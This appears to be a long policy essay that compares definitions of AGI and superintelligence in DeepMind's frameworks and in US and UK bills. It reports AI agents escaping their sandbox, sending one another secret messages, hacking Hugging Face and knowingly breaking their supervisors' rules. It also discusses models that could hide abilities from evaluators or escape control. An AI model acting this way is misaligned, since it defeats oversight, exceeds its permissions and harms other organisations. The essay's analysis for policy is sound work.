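Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them. One is to judge a system by its capabilities rather than its processes. A system doesn't have to understand or feel anything to count as AGI, so evaluators can rate it without settling the dispute between Searle and his critics over whether computers can understand. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research may one day make measuring processes practical too.

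The DeepMind framework's most important principle for a safety rule is to judge a system by its potential rather than its deployment. A system qualifies if it can do the required tasks well enough in a test, even if nobody has put it to work. A company might keep a very capable model in the laboratory for legal or ethical reasons. That model could count as AGI under the DeepMind framework, so a regulator could act before its release, whereas a definition based on jobs replaced would exclude it because it has replaced no workers.

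The other principles are less contentious. A system must handle many kinds of problems well, so a model that attempts every kind but often gets the answer wrong falls short. AGI requires some metacognitive skills, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help. It doesn't require physical skills, though they make a system more general. Tests should resemble tasks people value in real life, even if the results are hard to grade automatically. A definition should also mark stages toward AGI and beyond it, instead of a single endpoint.

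### The grid

The framework is a grid with six rows for levels of performance and two columns for narrow and general systems. The examples of general systems date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | A calculator | Online workers doing small tasks for a computer program |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
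| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (first called Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question. For example, evaluators would compare a system's English writing only with the writing of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system at the 90th percentile writes better than 90 out of 100 of them.

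A general system's level is the standard it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on some. In 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the best language models Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, and so rated them Emerging overall. They recommended that developers publish each model's levels on different tasks along with the model.

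The grid also helps explain why people who agree about a system's abilities disagree about whether it is AGI. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI matches many earlier definitions, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI, two levels higher.

### Ability and autonomy

Morris and colleagues measure autonomy on a separate scale, according to how people and the system divide the work:

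| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Risks they list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | No new ones |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts | Checking grammar | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Excessive trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
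| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI share the work as equals | Training at chess against an AI | One-sided emotional attachment, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads and a person gives guidance | AI-driven scientific discovery | Mass job losses, widespread loss of purpose |
| 5: Agent | AI acts on its own | An autonomous personal assistant | Misalignment (pursuing goals its makers didn't intend), concentration of power |

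Greater ability makes higher autonomy possible, but people choose how much to allow. A hospital could have a model suggest a dose for a doctor to review, or let the same model set the infusion pump directly. The model is equally capable either way, but in the second case nobody checks the dose before the patient receives it.

Separating ability from autonomy suits a risk-based rule because regulators can attach different duties to each. Aviation authorities similarly certify an aircraft's design, then apply stricter operating rules to an airline than to a private owner flying the same model. An AI law could require developers to test any highly capable model before release, and require further safeguards from customers who let it act alone. OpenAI's charter combines the two by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems", so a company could argue that an extremely capable model isn't AGI because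 a person has to approve each step.

But autonomy is easy to change. A customer can take a model sold as a consultant and write a short program that carries out its suggestions and feeds the results back to it. A system may also take more autonomy than anyone gave it, as the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did. Regulators therefore shouldn't excuse a developer from testing just because the developer intends the model for modest uses.

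The definition of the highest autonomy level assumes good behaviour. Morris and colleagues write that a level 5 agent implicitly acts in an aligned way without constant oversight and consults people when appropriate. Taken literally, this excludes an agent that acts alone and ignores its instructions, although that kind of agent most needs regulating. A legal version would have to define autonomy without this assumption.

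Morris and colleagues also link risks to levels of ability. Below Expert AGI, they expect most harm to come from how people use AI. Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes but could displace many workers. They associate extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators, mainly with Exceptional AGI and superintelligence. But an overall level, like the AGI Score, can hide the few abilities that make a system dangerous. Morris and colleagues recognise that the order in which a system gains abilities matters, and warn against one that masters chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. A regulator would learn more about that system from its chemistry rating than from its overall level.

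### What the grid leaves open

Morris and colleagues did not supply a test. They left open which tasks count, how many a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They wanted a wide range of people and institutions to help choose, and proposed a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks. Adding tasks makes it harder for a company to train for the test, but it also means the same model could earn a different level a year later.

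"Levels of AGI" suggests different pass marks for reaching a level. It defines a level by performance on "most" tasks and says that passing a majority of a future benchmark would be enough for practical purposes. But it also predicts that the required share will be very high, though probably below 100%. It adds that one can show a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. By that standard, a few failures might be enough to rule a system out. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can't.

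The human comparison is also unclear. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no definite meaning, since people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has fixed how much time or money each side may use. Restricting the comparison to skilled adults helps, but someone still has to decide who is skilled. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw. This compares the program with the general public, most of whom can't draw well, and not with artists.

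The columns are crude too, since there are only two, narrow and general. A system that can do all legal work but nothing else is much broader than a chess program, yet the grid would probably put both in the narrow column.

### Rating GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra's scores show how much these choices matter. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists them: 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), and 41.4% on AutomationBench (automation).

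None of these figures is a percentile. A system that completes 41.4% of a set of tasks would rank at the bottom of skilled adults if most of them completed 80%, and near the top if most completed 10%. To place Astra on the grid, someone would have to give the same tasks to enough skilled adults to estimate its percentile.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer, because ARC Prize did test people. On nearly every level, Astra with one of the two harnesses beat the median player among those who finished. If those players count as skilled adults, Astra is at least Competent at unfamiliar puzzle games.

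No such comparison exists for most other tasks, so the ratings below are invented. They describe a model whose performance is uneven in roughly the way Astra's results suggest.

| Task | Invented rating |
|---|---|
| 1. Research mathematics | Exceptional |
| 2. Answering factual questions | Expert |
| 3. Programming | Expert |
| 4. Unfamiliar puzzle games | Competent |
| 5. Writing office reports | Competent |
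| 6. Operating unfamiliar office software | Emerging |
| 7. Following a full-length film | Emerging |
| 8. Learning a new job over a month | Emerging |
| 9. Knowing when to ask for help | Emerging |
| 10. Judging the mood of a meeting | Emerging |

The model's overall level is the highest one it reaches on the required share of tasks:

| Task list | More than half required | 90% required |
|---|---|---|
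| Tasks 1–5 | Expert AGI | Competent AGI |
| Tasks 1–7 | Competent AGI | Emerging AGI |
| Tasks 1–10 | Emerging AGI | Emerging AGI |

The same model can therefore be rated Emerging, Competent or Expert, depending on the task list and the pass mark. A company that wanted to announce a breakthrough would prefer tasks 1–5 and a low pass mark, but it would argue for all ten tasks if a law imposed duties on Competent AGI. Even the shortest list includes some learning, since players have to work out the rules of the puzzle games themselves.

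The framework passes the timing test because evaluators could rate a finished model before its release. It fails the repeatability test until someone specifies the tasks, the pass mark and the human sample. The overall level is a weak guide to risk, but separate ratings for dangerous skills and the framework's autonomy scale are more useful. Companies could manipulate the level through the choice of tasks or by leaving a few harmless abilities undeveloped.

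Nobody has the authority to assign a level either. All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind, whose own models would be rated. Aguilera Briones observes that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use working definitions that suit their own plans and accounts of risk. These interests don't make the grid wrong, but a government that adopted it would need an independent body to do the rating.

### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

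In March 2026 another DeepMind group, which also included Morris and Legg, proposed a way to do some of the missing measurement. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the basic ones.

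Evaluators would give a system many tasks for each faculty, using questions that its developer has never seen and that an independent party has checked. They would give people the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools, and then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. The result would be a profile somewhat like the one behind the AGI Score, but with a measured human sample for comparison.

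The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. This is clearer than "skilled adults", but it can produce very different results. If 5 in every 100 of these adults can program, and a system programs better than one of those five, it is at the 20th percentile of programmers, which falls short of Competent. It is at the 96th percentile of the whole sample, because it also beats the 95 who can't program. A regulator worried about hacking would learn more from the comparison with programmers, while one who wanted to know how the system compares with ordinary people would learn more from the comparison with the whole sample.

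Burnell and colleagues don't convert a system's profile into a level. They say a system above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, while one below the median in any of them would probably struggle in some. They consider existing tests inadequate, with large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build better tests.

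They also say that a cognitive profile is only part of what a regulator needs. It shows what a system can do, but not what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks.

### Minimal AGI

Legg has proposed a simpler division between minimal and full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including the ability to create new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it.

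Legg has also suggested how to recognise AGI. A system would first have to pass tests of all the typical tasks. Teams of people with full access to its inner details would then spend months looking for an ordinary task it can't do. If they found none, it would count as AGI. Legg had made the same argument earlier on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he accepted that an undiscovered weakness might remain but thought it wouldn't matter in practice.

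This avoids a fixed list that companies could train for, but the result depends on how hard the searchers try. It would also make a poor trigger for safety duties, because a model that could attack a power grid would be exempt as long as searchers kept finding a harmless task it did badly, such as following a film.

DeepMind's definitions still vary, so a statute that adopted one would need to specify which. In September 2026 the company launched an institute for essays on AGI, with Legg as managing editor. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which sounds more like full AGI than minimal AGI. Legg said at the time that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. The grid requires a superintelligence to outperform every individual human, but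 the later report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, describes superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people.

### A scale with numbers

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) tried to replace levels described in words with numerical ones. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by how much energy they could use. Chojecki scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten qualities, including autonomy, generality, planning, memory and economic output, and combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean, so one very low score pulls down the total. The scale also measures how much a system improves itself for each unit of resources it chooses to spend. Each level has numerical minimums, which Chojecki calls gates.

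For each quality, an evaluator converts a raw result *r* into a score using a lower anchor *L* and an upper anchor *U*:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r-L}{U-L}$$

Results below the lower anchor count as 0, and those above the upper anchor count as 1. Suppose a system's raw result for autonomy is 0.5 and the lower anchor is 0.2. The system scores 0.5 if the upper anchor is 0.8, but 0.75 if it is 0.6. If the next level required a score of 0.7, the choice of upper anchor would determine whether the system reached it.

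Chojecki suggests a well-tuned language model as a possible lower anchor and a team of experts as a possible upper one. Language models improve quickly, so unless someone fixed the lower anchor, a system's score would fall each year even if the system stayed the same. Chojecki also stipulates the gates, and illustrates them with synthetic experiments. Anyone who accepted these choices could apply the scale consistently, which the DeepMind grid doesn't allow. But there is no evidence that systems become more dangerous at the thresholds Chojecki chose. The measurement of self-improvement is the most promising part for a regulator, because if a system can make itself more capable, the tests it passed before release may no longer reflect what it can do.

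### The levels in the House of Lords

On January 29, 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked in the British Parliament whether the government planned to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Lord Tarassenko, a peer who belongs to no party, replied that DeepMind's paper on levels of AGI had the best definition of superintelligence. He said that by this definition, AlphaFold was already superhuman in a narrow field, but general AI was still only at level 1 (*Superintelligent AI Debate*, republished by the parliamentary debates website Parallel Parliament, 2026).

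Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and supported a commission on the ethics of superintelligence instead. He also wanted the government to prepare for the much closer move from level 1 to level 2, which he thought was "likely to be attained by the next generation of frontier models". He called for a consultation on regulating such systems and on whether to give the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, legal power to examine them. The Institute relied on voluntary agreements with companies at the time.

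The levels were useful here because they allowed Tarassenko to make a proposal about the next step in a debate about a distant endpoint. But he called level 2 systems "general AGI" and also spoke of "narrow AGI", which doesn't exist in the grid because AGI there is always general. A bill based on his proposal would also need to name the level, because the grid labels level 1 systems "Emerging AGI", and a law that regulated "AGI" in DeepMind's sense could have covered the ChatGPT of 2023.

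Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the government, said that Tarassenko had "brought precision to the definitions" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). She defended the existing approach, in which regulators such as those for finance and communications oversee most AI where people use it, and would not say whether the government would legislate. By then the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models for potentially harmful capabilities, which did not require deciding what level any of them had reached.

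## United States bills that define superintelligence by human-level performance and autonomy

Two bills in the US Congress would define superintelligence in law. The first, from September 2025, would have the government test the largest AI models and advise Congress on how close they are to superintelligence. The second, from September 2026, would ban superintelligence and imprison people who build it. Both bills compare AI with human performance and address systems that could escape human control.

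### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, separates AI that governments should prohibit from AI that they should manage. The main thing to prohibit is runaway development of superintelligence, and definitions for this purpose should be "as crisp as possible" so that inspectors can verify and enforce the ban. General AI systems, which already exist and have many grey areas, need capable institutions more than a sharp definition.

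Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, treats AGI as the overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The institute turned this account into a policy proposal, *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools*, in February 2025. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, as self-driving cars and trading bots can. The 2023 language model GPT-4 lacks strong autonomy but has strong generality, which means it has a wide scope and can do tasks that nobody specifically trained it for. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 both meet this standard.

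The institute argues that human beings are the only creatures with all three properties, so a machine that had them could replace people instead of serving as their tool. It could also run faster than a person and copy itself. The proposal therefore counts how many of the three are strong and sets stricter duties as the number rises:

| Risk tier | Condition | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
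|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None strong | None | None |
| 1 | One strong | None | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Two strong | Registration with the developer's national authority | Official approval of a company study showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| 3 | All three strong (AGI) | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Certified mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
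| 4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit |

Tier 2 follows the model of nuclear power, where an operator must submit a numerical estimate of meltdown risk. Tier 3 goes much further by requiring a kind of proof that nobody has produced for a large neural network, so it amounts to a ban on releasing AGI built with current methods. The institute hopes that AI will eventually write software whose behaviour people can prove, which could replace the networks.

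Only tier 4 does not depend on the three properties. Aguirre favours compute limits because the chips are scarce and expensive, and because auditors with good rules can count operations with little ambiguity. The limit on running a model matters as well as the limit on training it, because a system running at 10^20 FLOP per second would perform 10^27 operations in about 116 days. A developer that saved computation on training could therefore soon use as much running the model.

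The lower tiers are a better measure of how hard a system would be to control than of how much damage a person could do with it. The institute puts AlphaFold and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, in tier 1 because each has one strong property. A narrow program that designed deadly viruses would also be in tier 1. Its developer would face an audit before releasing it but no duty before training it, so someone who stole a copy from the laboratory could use it before any audit took place.

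### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) defines "advanced" AI and superintelligence separately. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2025. An advanced system is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and every duty in the bill depends on this threshold.

The developer of an advanced system would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A developer that refused could not release the system and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to begin a training run, so the department could ask for information before a model exists.

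The programme would test how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control, scheming, use as a weapon and threats to critical infrastructure. Some of the definitions are very broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which would cover a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French. Such breadth does little harm here because the definitions are used to decide what to test for, though it would be alarming in a criminal law.

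Superintelligence has its own definition. It is AI that exhibits, or that someone can "easily" modify to exhibit, all of these traits:

1. It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks".
3. It can potentially change or improve itself, without human help, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

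The first trait corresponds to Aguirre's autonomy, and the second combines generality with intelligence. The third has no counterpart in Aguirre's account. The second trait only requires a system to match people, so many systems that others would call AGI could count as superintelligence if they had the other two traits.

The words "easily be modified" mean that a model sold only to answer questions could still have the first trait, since customers can make it act alone. But the bill doesn't explain what counts as easy, and the third trait also uses the vague words "potentially" and "plausibly". A court could read the third trait's final phrase, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", either as a comment on self-modification or as a further condition that someone has to prove.

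These questions matter less because nobody's duties depend on the answers. The programme would help Congress determine whether AI could reach superintelligence, and would draw up options for preventing or managing it "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise", which could include nationalisation. The energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

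If the bill required tests only for superintelligent models, a developer could refuse them by claiming that its model didn't match people in most domains, and the department would need the test results to prove otherwise. Because compute is the trigger, the department can test a model first and argue afterwards about whether it is superintelligent. This follows Aguirre's principle fairly closely, since the bill bases the enforceable part on a number and leaves the vague part to an institution that can study it.

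The compute threshold in S. 2938 meets the criteria for timing and, for anyone with the developer's records, repeatability. Like any compute limit, it does worse on risk relevance and resistance to gaming. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of advanced AI, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The old export limit on computer speed needed six revisions within a decade, and each revision to the bill's definition would need an act of Congress.

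The bill also has no pass mark. Hawley and Blumenthal designed the programme to gather evidence for a later law, which is a defensible first step. But a developer complies by taking part and supplying what the department requests, so it could release a dangerous model even if that model had done very badly in the tests.

By June 2026 the Senate had not debated the bill on the floor, according to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a page on the legislation tracker LegisLetter.

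### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced a much stricter bill on September 3, 2026. At first they released only a summary. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Their examples of disempowerment included "undermining the U.S. government".

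The wording had changed by the time the sponsors introduced the bill on September 23. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, describes the first definition as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second covers any system that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A British bill similarly defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. The Sanders bill would ban any system that met either of its definitions.

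The seemingly small changes to the first definition could reverse the verdict on whether a system meets it. Suppose evaluators agree on a list of 20 domains, and a system beats people in seven, equals them in five and does worse in eight.

| Wording | Standard | Domains that count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, second trait | Match or exceed people in most domains | 12 of 20 | Met |
| Ban Act, summary of September 3 | Match or exceed people in a broad range | 12 of 20 | Probably met |
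| Ban Act, as introduced on September 23 | Exceed people in most domains | 7 of 20 | Not met |

If the system matched people in only one domain instead of five, its total would fall to eight and it would no longer have the trait in S. 2938. A prosecutor could still argue that eight domains are a broad range. The sponsors therefore improved the definition by replacing "broad range" with "most", although someone still has to choose the domains.

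The introduced bill also covers any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine. This part of the bill matters more than either definition. It lists six such traits, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them. The ban on deployment would include use inside the developer's own company.

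The first trait on the list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan, relying on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, calls self-modification a warning sign. But Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with these traits, and Reason reads the text the same way.

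Some of these traits are close to real dangers, but others are common. Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, won partly by bluffing, which deceives humans. A spam filter modifies its own functions, in a modest sense, when it retrains itself on the messages a user deletes. A court might exclude such programs because they are very unlikely to lead to superintelligence, but it would need a theory of what does, and researchers don't agree on one.

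The bill does contain one precise rule, an immediate pause on work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the figure in S. 2938. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

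The Senate version is S. 5493. In an Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Both this bill and S. 2938 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

### Is GPT-6 Astra superintelligent?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The model is a good test case because OpenAI's president said it had reached AGI and many experts disagreed.

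| Condition | Evidence about Astra | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938: works alone for long periods toward broad objectives | It can carry out complex work without step-by-step guidance, though OpenAI expects people to direct it at a higher level | Probably |
| S. 2938: matches or exceeds people in most domains | It scored 97.6% on very hard mathematics but 41.4% on a test of automation, and few tests compare it with people | Disputed |
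| S. 2938: could modify itself in ways that might escape control | It writes software very well, but OpenAI has not reported that it altered itself to escape control | Disputed |
| Ban Act: exceeds people in most domains | The same mixed results, against a higher standard | Disputed |
| Ban Act: could destroy or disempower humanity | No known evidence | Probably not |
| Ban Act: can get around restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI found that it could reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity | Almost certainly |

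OpenAI's lawyers could keep Astra outside the definition in S. 2938 by successfully arguing that it lacks any one of the required traits. They would have little reason to try, because the company's duties would stay the same. If OpenAI trained Astra with more than 10^26 operations, as is likely, the model would have to go through the testing programme whether or not it met the definition.

Under the Ban Act, the lawyers would have to win every argument, and they would probably lose the one about hacking. Astra stayed within its permissions in OpenAI's test, but that wouldn't help them, because the test measured what the model tends to do and the precursor concerns what it can do. OpenAI also restricts the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers, but that wouldn't help either, because the bill forbids possession and internal use as well as public release.

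The chance that a court finds a model covered depends heavily on whether a definition requires "all" of its traits or joins them with "or". If a court is 60% likely to find each of three traits, independently, the chance that it finds all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 94%. With six traits and only a 30% chance of finding each, the chance of at least one is still 88%. Real findings would not be independent, since a very capable model is more likely to have several traits at once, so the true gap between "all" and "or" would be smaller.

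American law uses some definitions that require every condition and others that require only one. An invention must be new, useful and not obvious to get a patent, so an examiner can refuse a patent by showing that the invention lacks one of these qualities. In most states, prosecutors can convict a drunk driver by proving either a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit or actual impairment. Accepting either condition works reasonably well because each is dangerous on its own and police can check both. Each item on the Ban Act's list would also need to be dangerous on its own and possible to check. Helping to design a biological weapon is dangerous, and evaluators can test for it. Deceiving humans is too broad to be a crime for a machine's owner unless the law limits the purpose or the harm.

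### Reasons for a broad ban

Sanders and Casar base their case for a ban mainly on recent incidents in which companies lost control of their AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. In the incident that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents worked out how to reach the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. Axios adds that the agents were looking for the answers to an assignment and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules.

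The sponsors also point out that Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and Casar think none of the three companies has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises, and Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk.

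Some people who build these systems agree with the ban. Cappelletti reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a statement that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Another supporter, the Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, spoke only for himself and said that the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

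Timing is another good reason to include precursors. A system that could overthrow a government might be able to hide that ability from its testers, and a ban that applied only once they had found it could come too late. Acting on earlier signs, such as skill at hacking or at automating AI research, leaves time to respond. The OpenAI incident supports this part of the bill much better than it supports a definition based on human performance, because the agents broke into another company's computers without anyone having shown that they outperform people in most domains.

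### Objections to the ban

On the day of the announcement, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued in the statement (ITIF, 2026) that more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, though he accepted that advanced AI raises real questions for policymakers.

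Casar replied to this kind of worry that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. A ban on superintelligence alone might leave most medical AI untouched. But Castro was responding to a summary, and the objection is stronger against the bill that followed. That bill would forbid a hospital to possess a model that greatly accelerates research on better AI, even though such a model might also be very good at research on new drugs.

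Reason argues that the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use. The sponsors said in their September press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of precursors. The argument is hard to answer because the sponsors can't easily tell a court that current models lack a trait after telling the public that they have it. They could reply that they want to outlaw those models, but then the bill's name would be misleading, since its main effect would be on present systems that may fall well short of superintelligence.

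The criminal penalties make vague wording more serious. They run to 20 years in prison in some cases, and Reason notes that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. A manager who approved a training run while suspecting the model might learn to accelerate AI research could therefore face prosecution, even though nobody can be sure what a model can do until training is well under way. Without an exemption, the bill would also cover safety researchers who train a small deceptive model to study how to detect deception.

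American courts can strike down a criminal law if people can't tell what it forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had no reliable way to estimate that risk. They would have at least as much trouble judging whether a trait could lead to superintelligence.

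Sanders and Casar compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But nuclear law controls named materials, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, which inspectors can identify and weigh. Aguirre also compares AI with nuclear weapons, but likens enriched uranium to large amounts of compute rather than to intelligence. By Aguirre's standard, the Ban Act is vaguest where it most needs to be precise.

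The ban's definitions have mixed results on the five tests. They pass on timing for a rule about deployment, because evaluators could check for most of the precursors before a model's release, but they fail for a rule that also forbids development. They fail on repeatability because evaluators could interpret "could lead to" and "greatly accelerate" differently. Their main strength is risk relevance, where they do far better than a definition that compares AI with people across most domains. The new department and the courts would have authority to decide, though the department doesn't exist yet. A developer couldn't avoid the definitions by removing a single trait, as it could under S. 2938, but it could train a model to conceal an ability during evaluations.

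Even some groups that worry about superintelligence did not endorse the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors for acting but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Others objected to a pause in the United States without an agreement that also bound China. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, and Sanders cited Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev as a precedent. But the American pause would begin at once, regardless of the outcome.

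In an interview released on November 11, Casar called for a "skinny bill", narrower than the Ban Act, against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. The Ban Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with research, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating it. A workable bill could replace "greatly" with a number, such as twice an earlier rate of progress, and name the body that would measure it.

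### An order to call all AI "Super Intelligence"

President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake". A week later, on September 29, he signed an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with the new term and its abbreviation, "SI", according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for a professional association of privacy specialists. The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

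The order would not widen either bill, because each defines "artificial superintelligence" for its own purposes and a court would apply that definition regardless of what agencies called AI elsewhere. A future law that used the word "superintelligence" without defining it would be riskier. A company accused of building superintelligence could argue that the word usually means AI far beyond human ability, while a prosecutor could cite government documents that use it for spam filters.

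Agencies would also have to explain the difference to the public. If Congress passed S. 2938, the Department of Energy would test "super intelligence" systems, in the order's sense, to find out whether any might become artificial superintelligence. Under the Ban Act, one federal department could be encouraging small businesses to adopt "super intelligence" in the order's sense while another sought prison sentences for people who had built superintelligence as the act defines it.

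## The British bill that defines superintelligence by the harm it could do

A British bill would ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could do serious harm by overpowering or evading the British state. The definition doesn't compare AI to people. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on September 8, 2026, five days after Sanders and Casar announced theirs. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, wrote the text with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

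### The bill in Parliament

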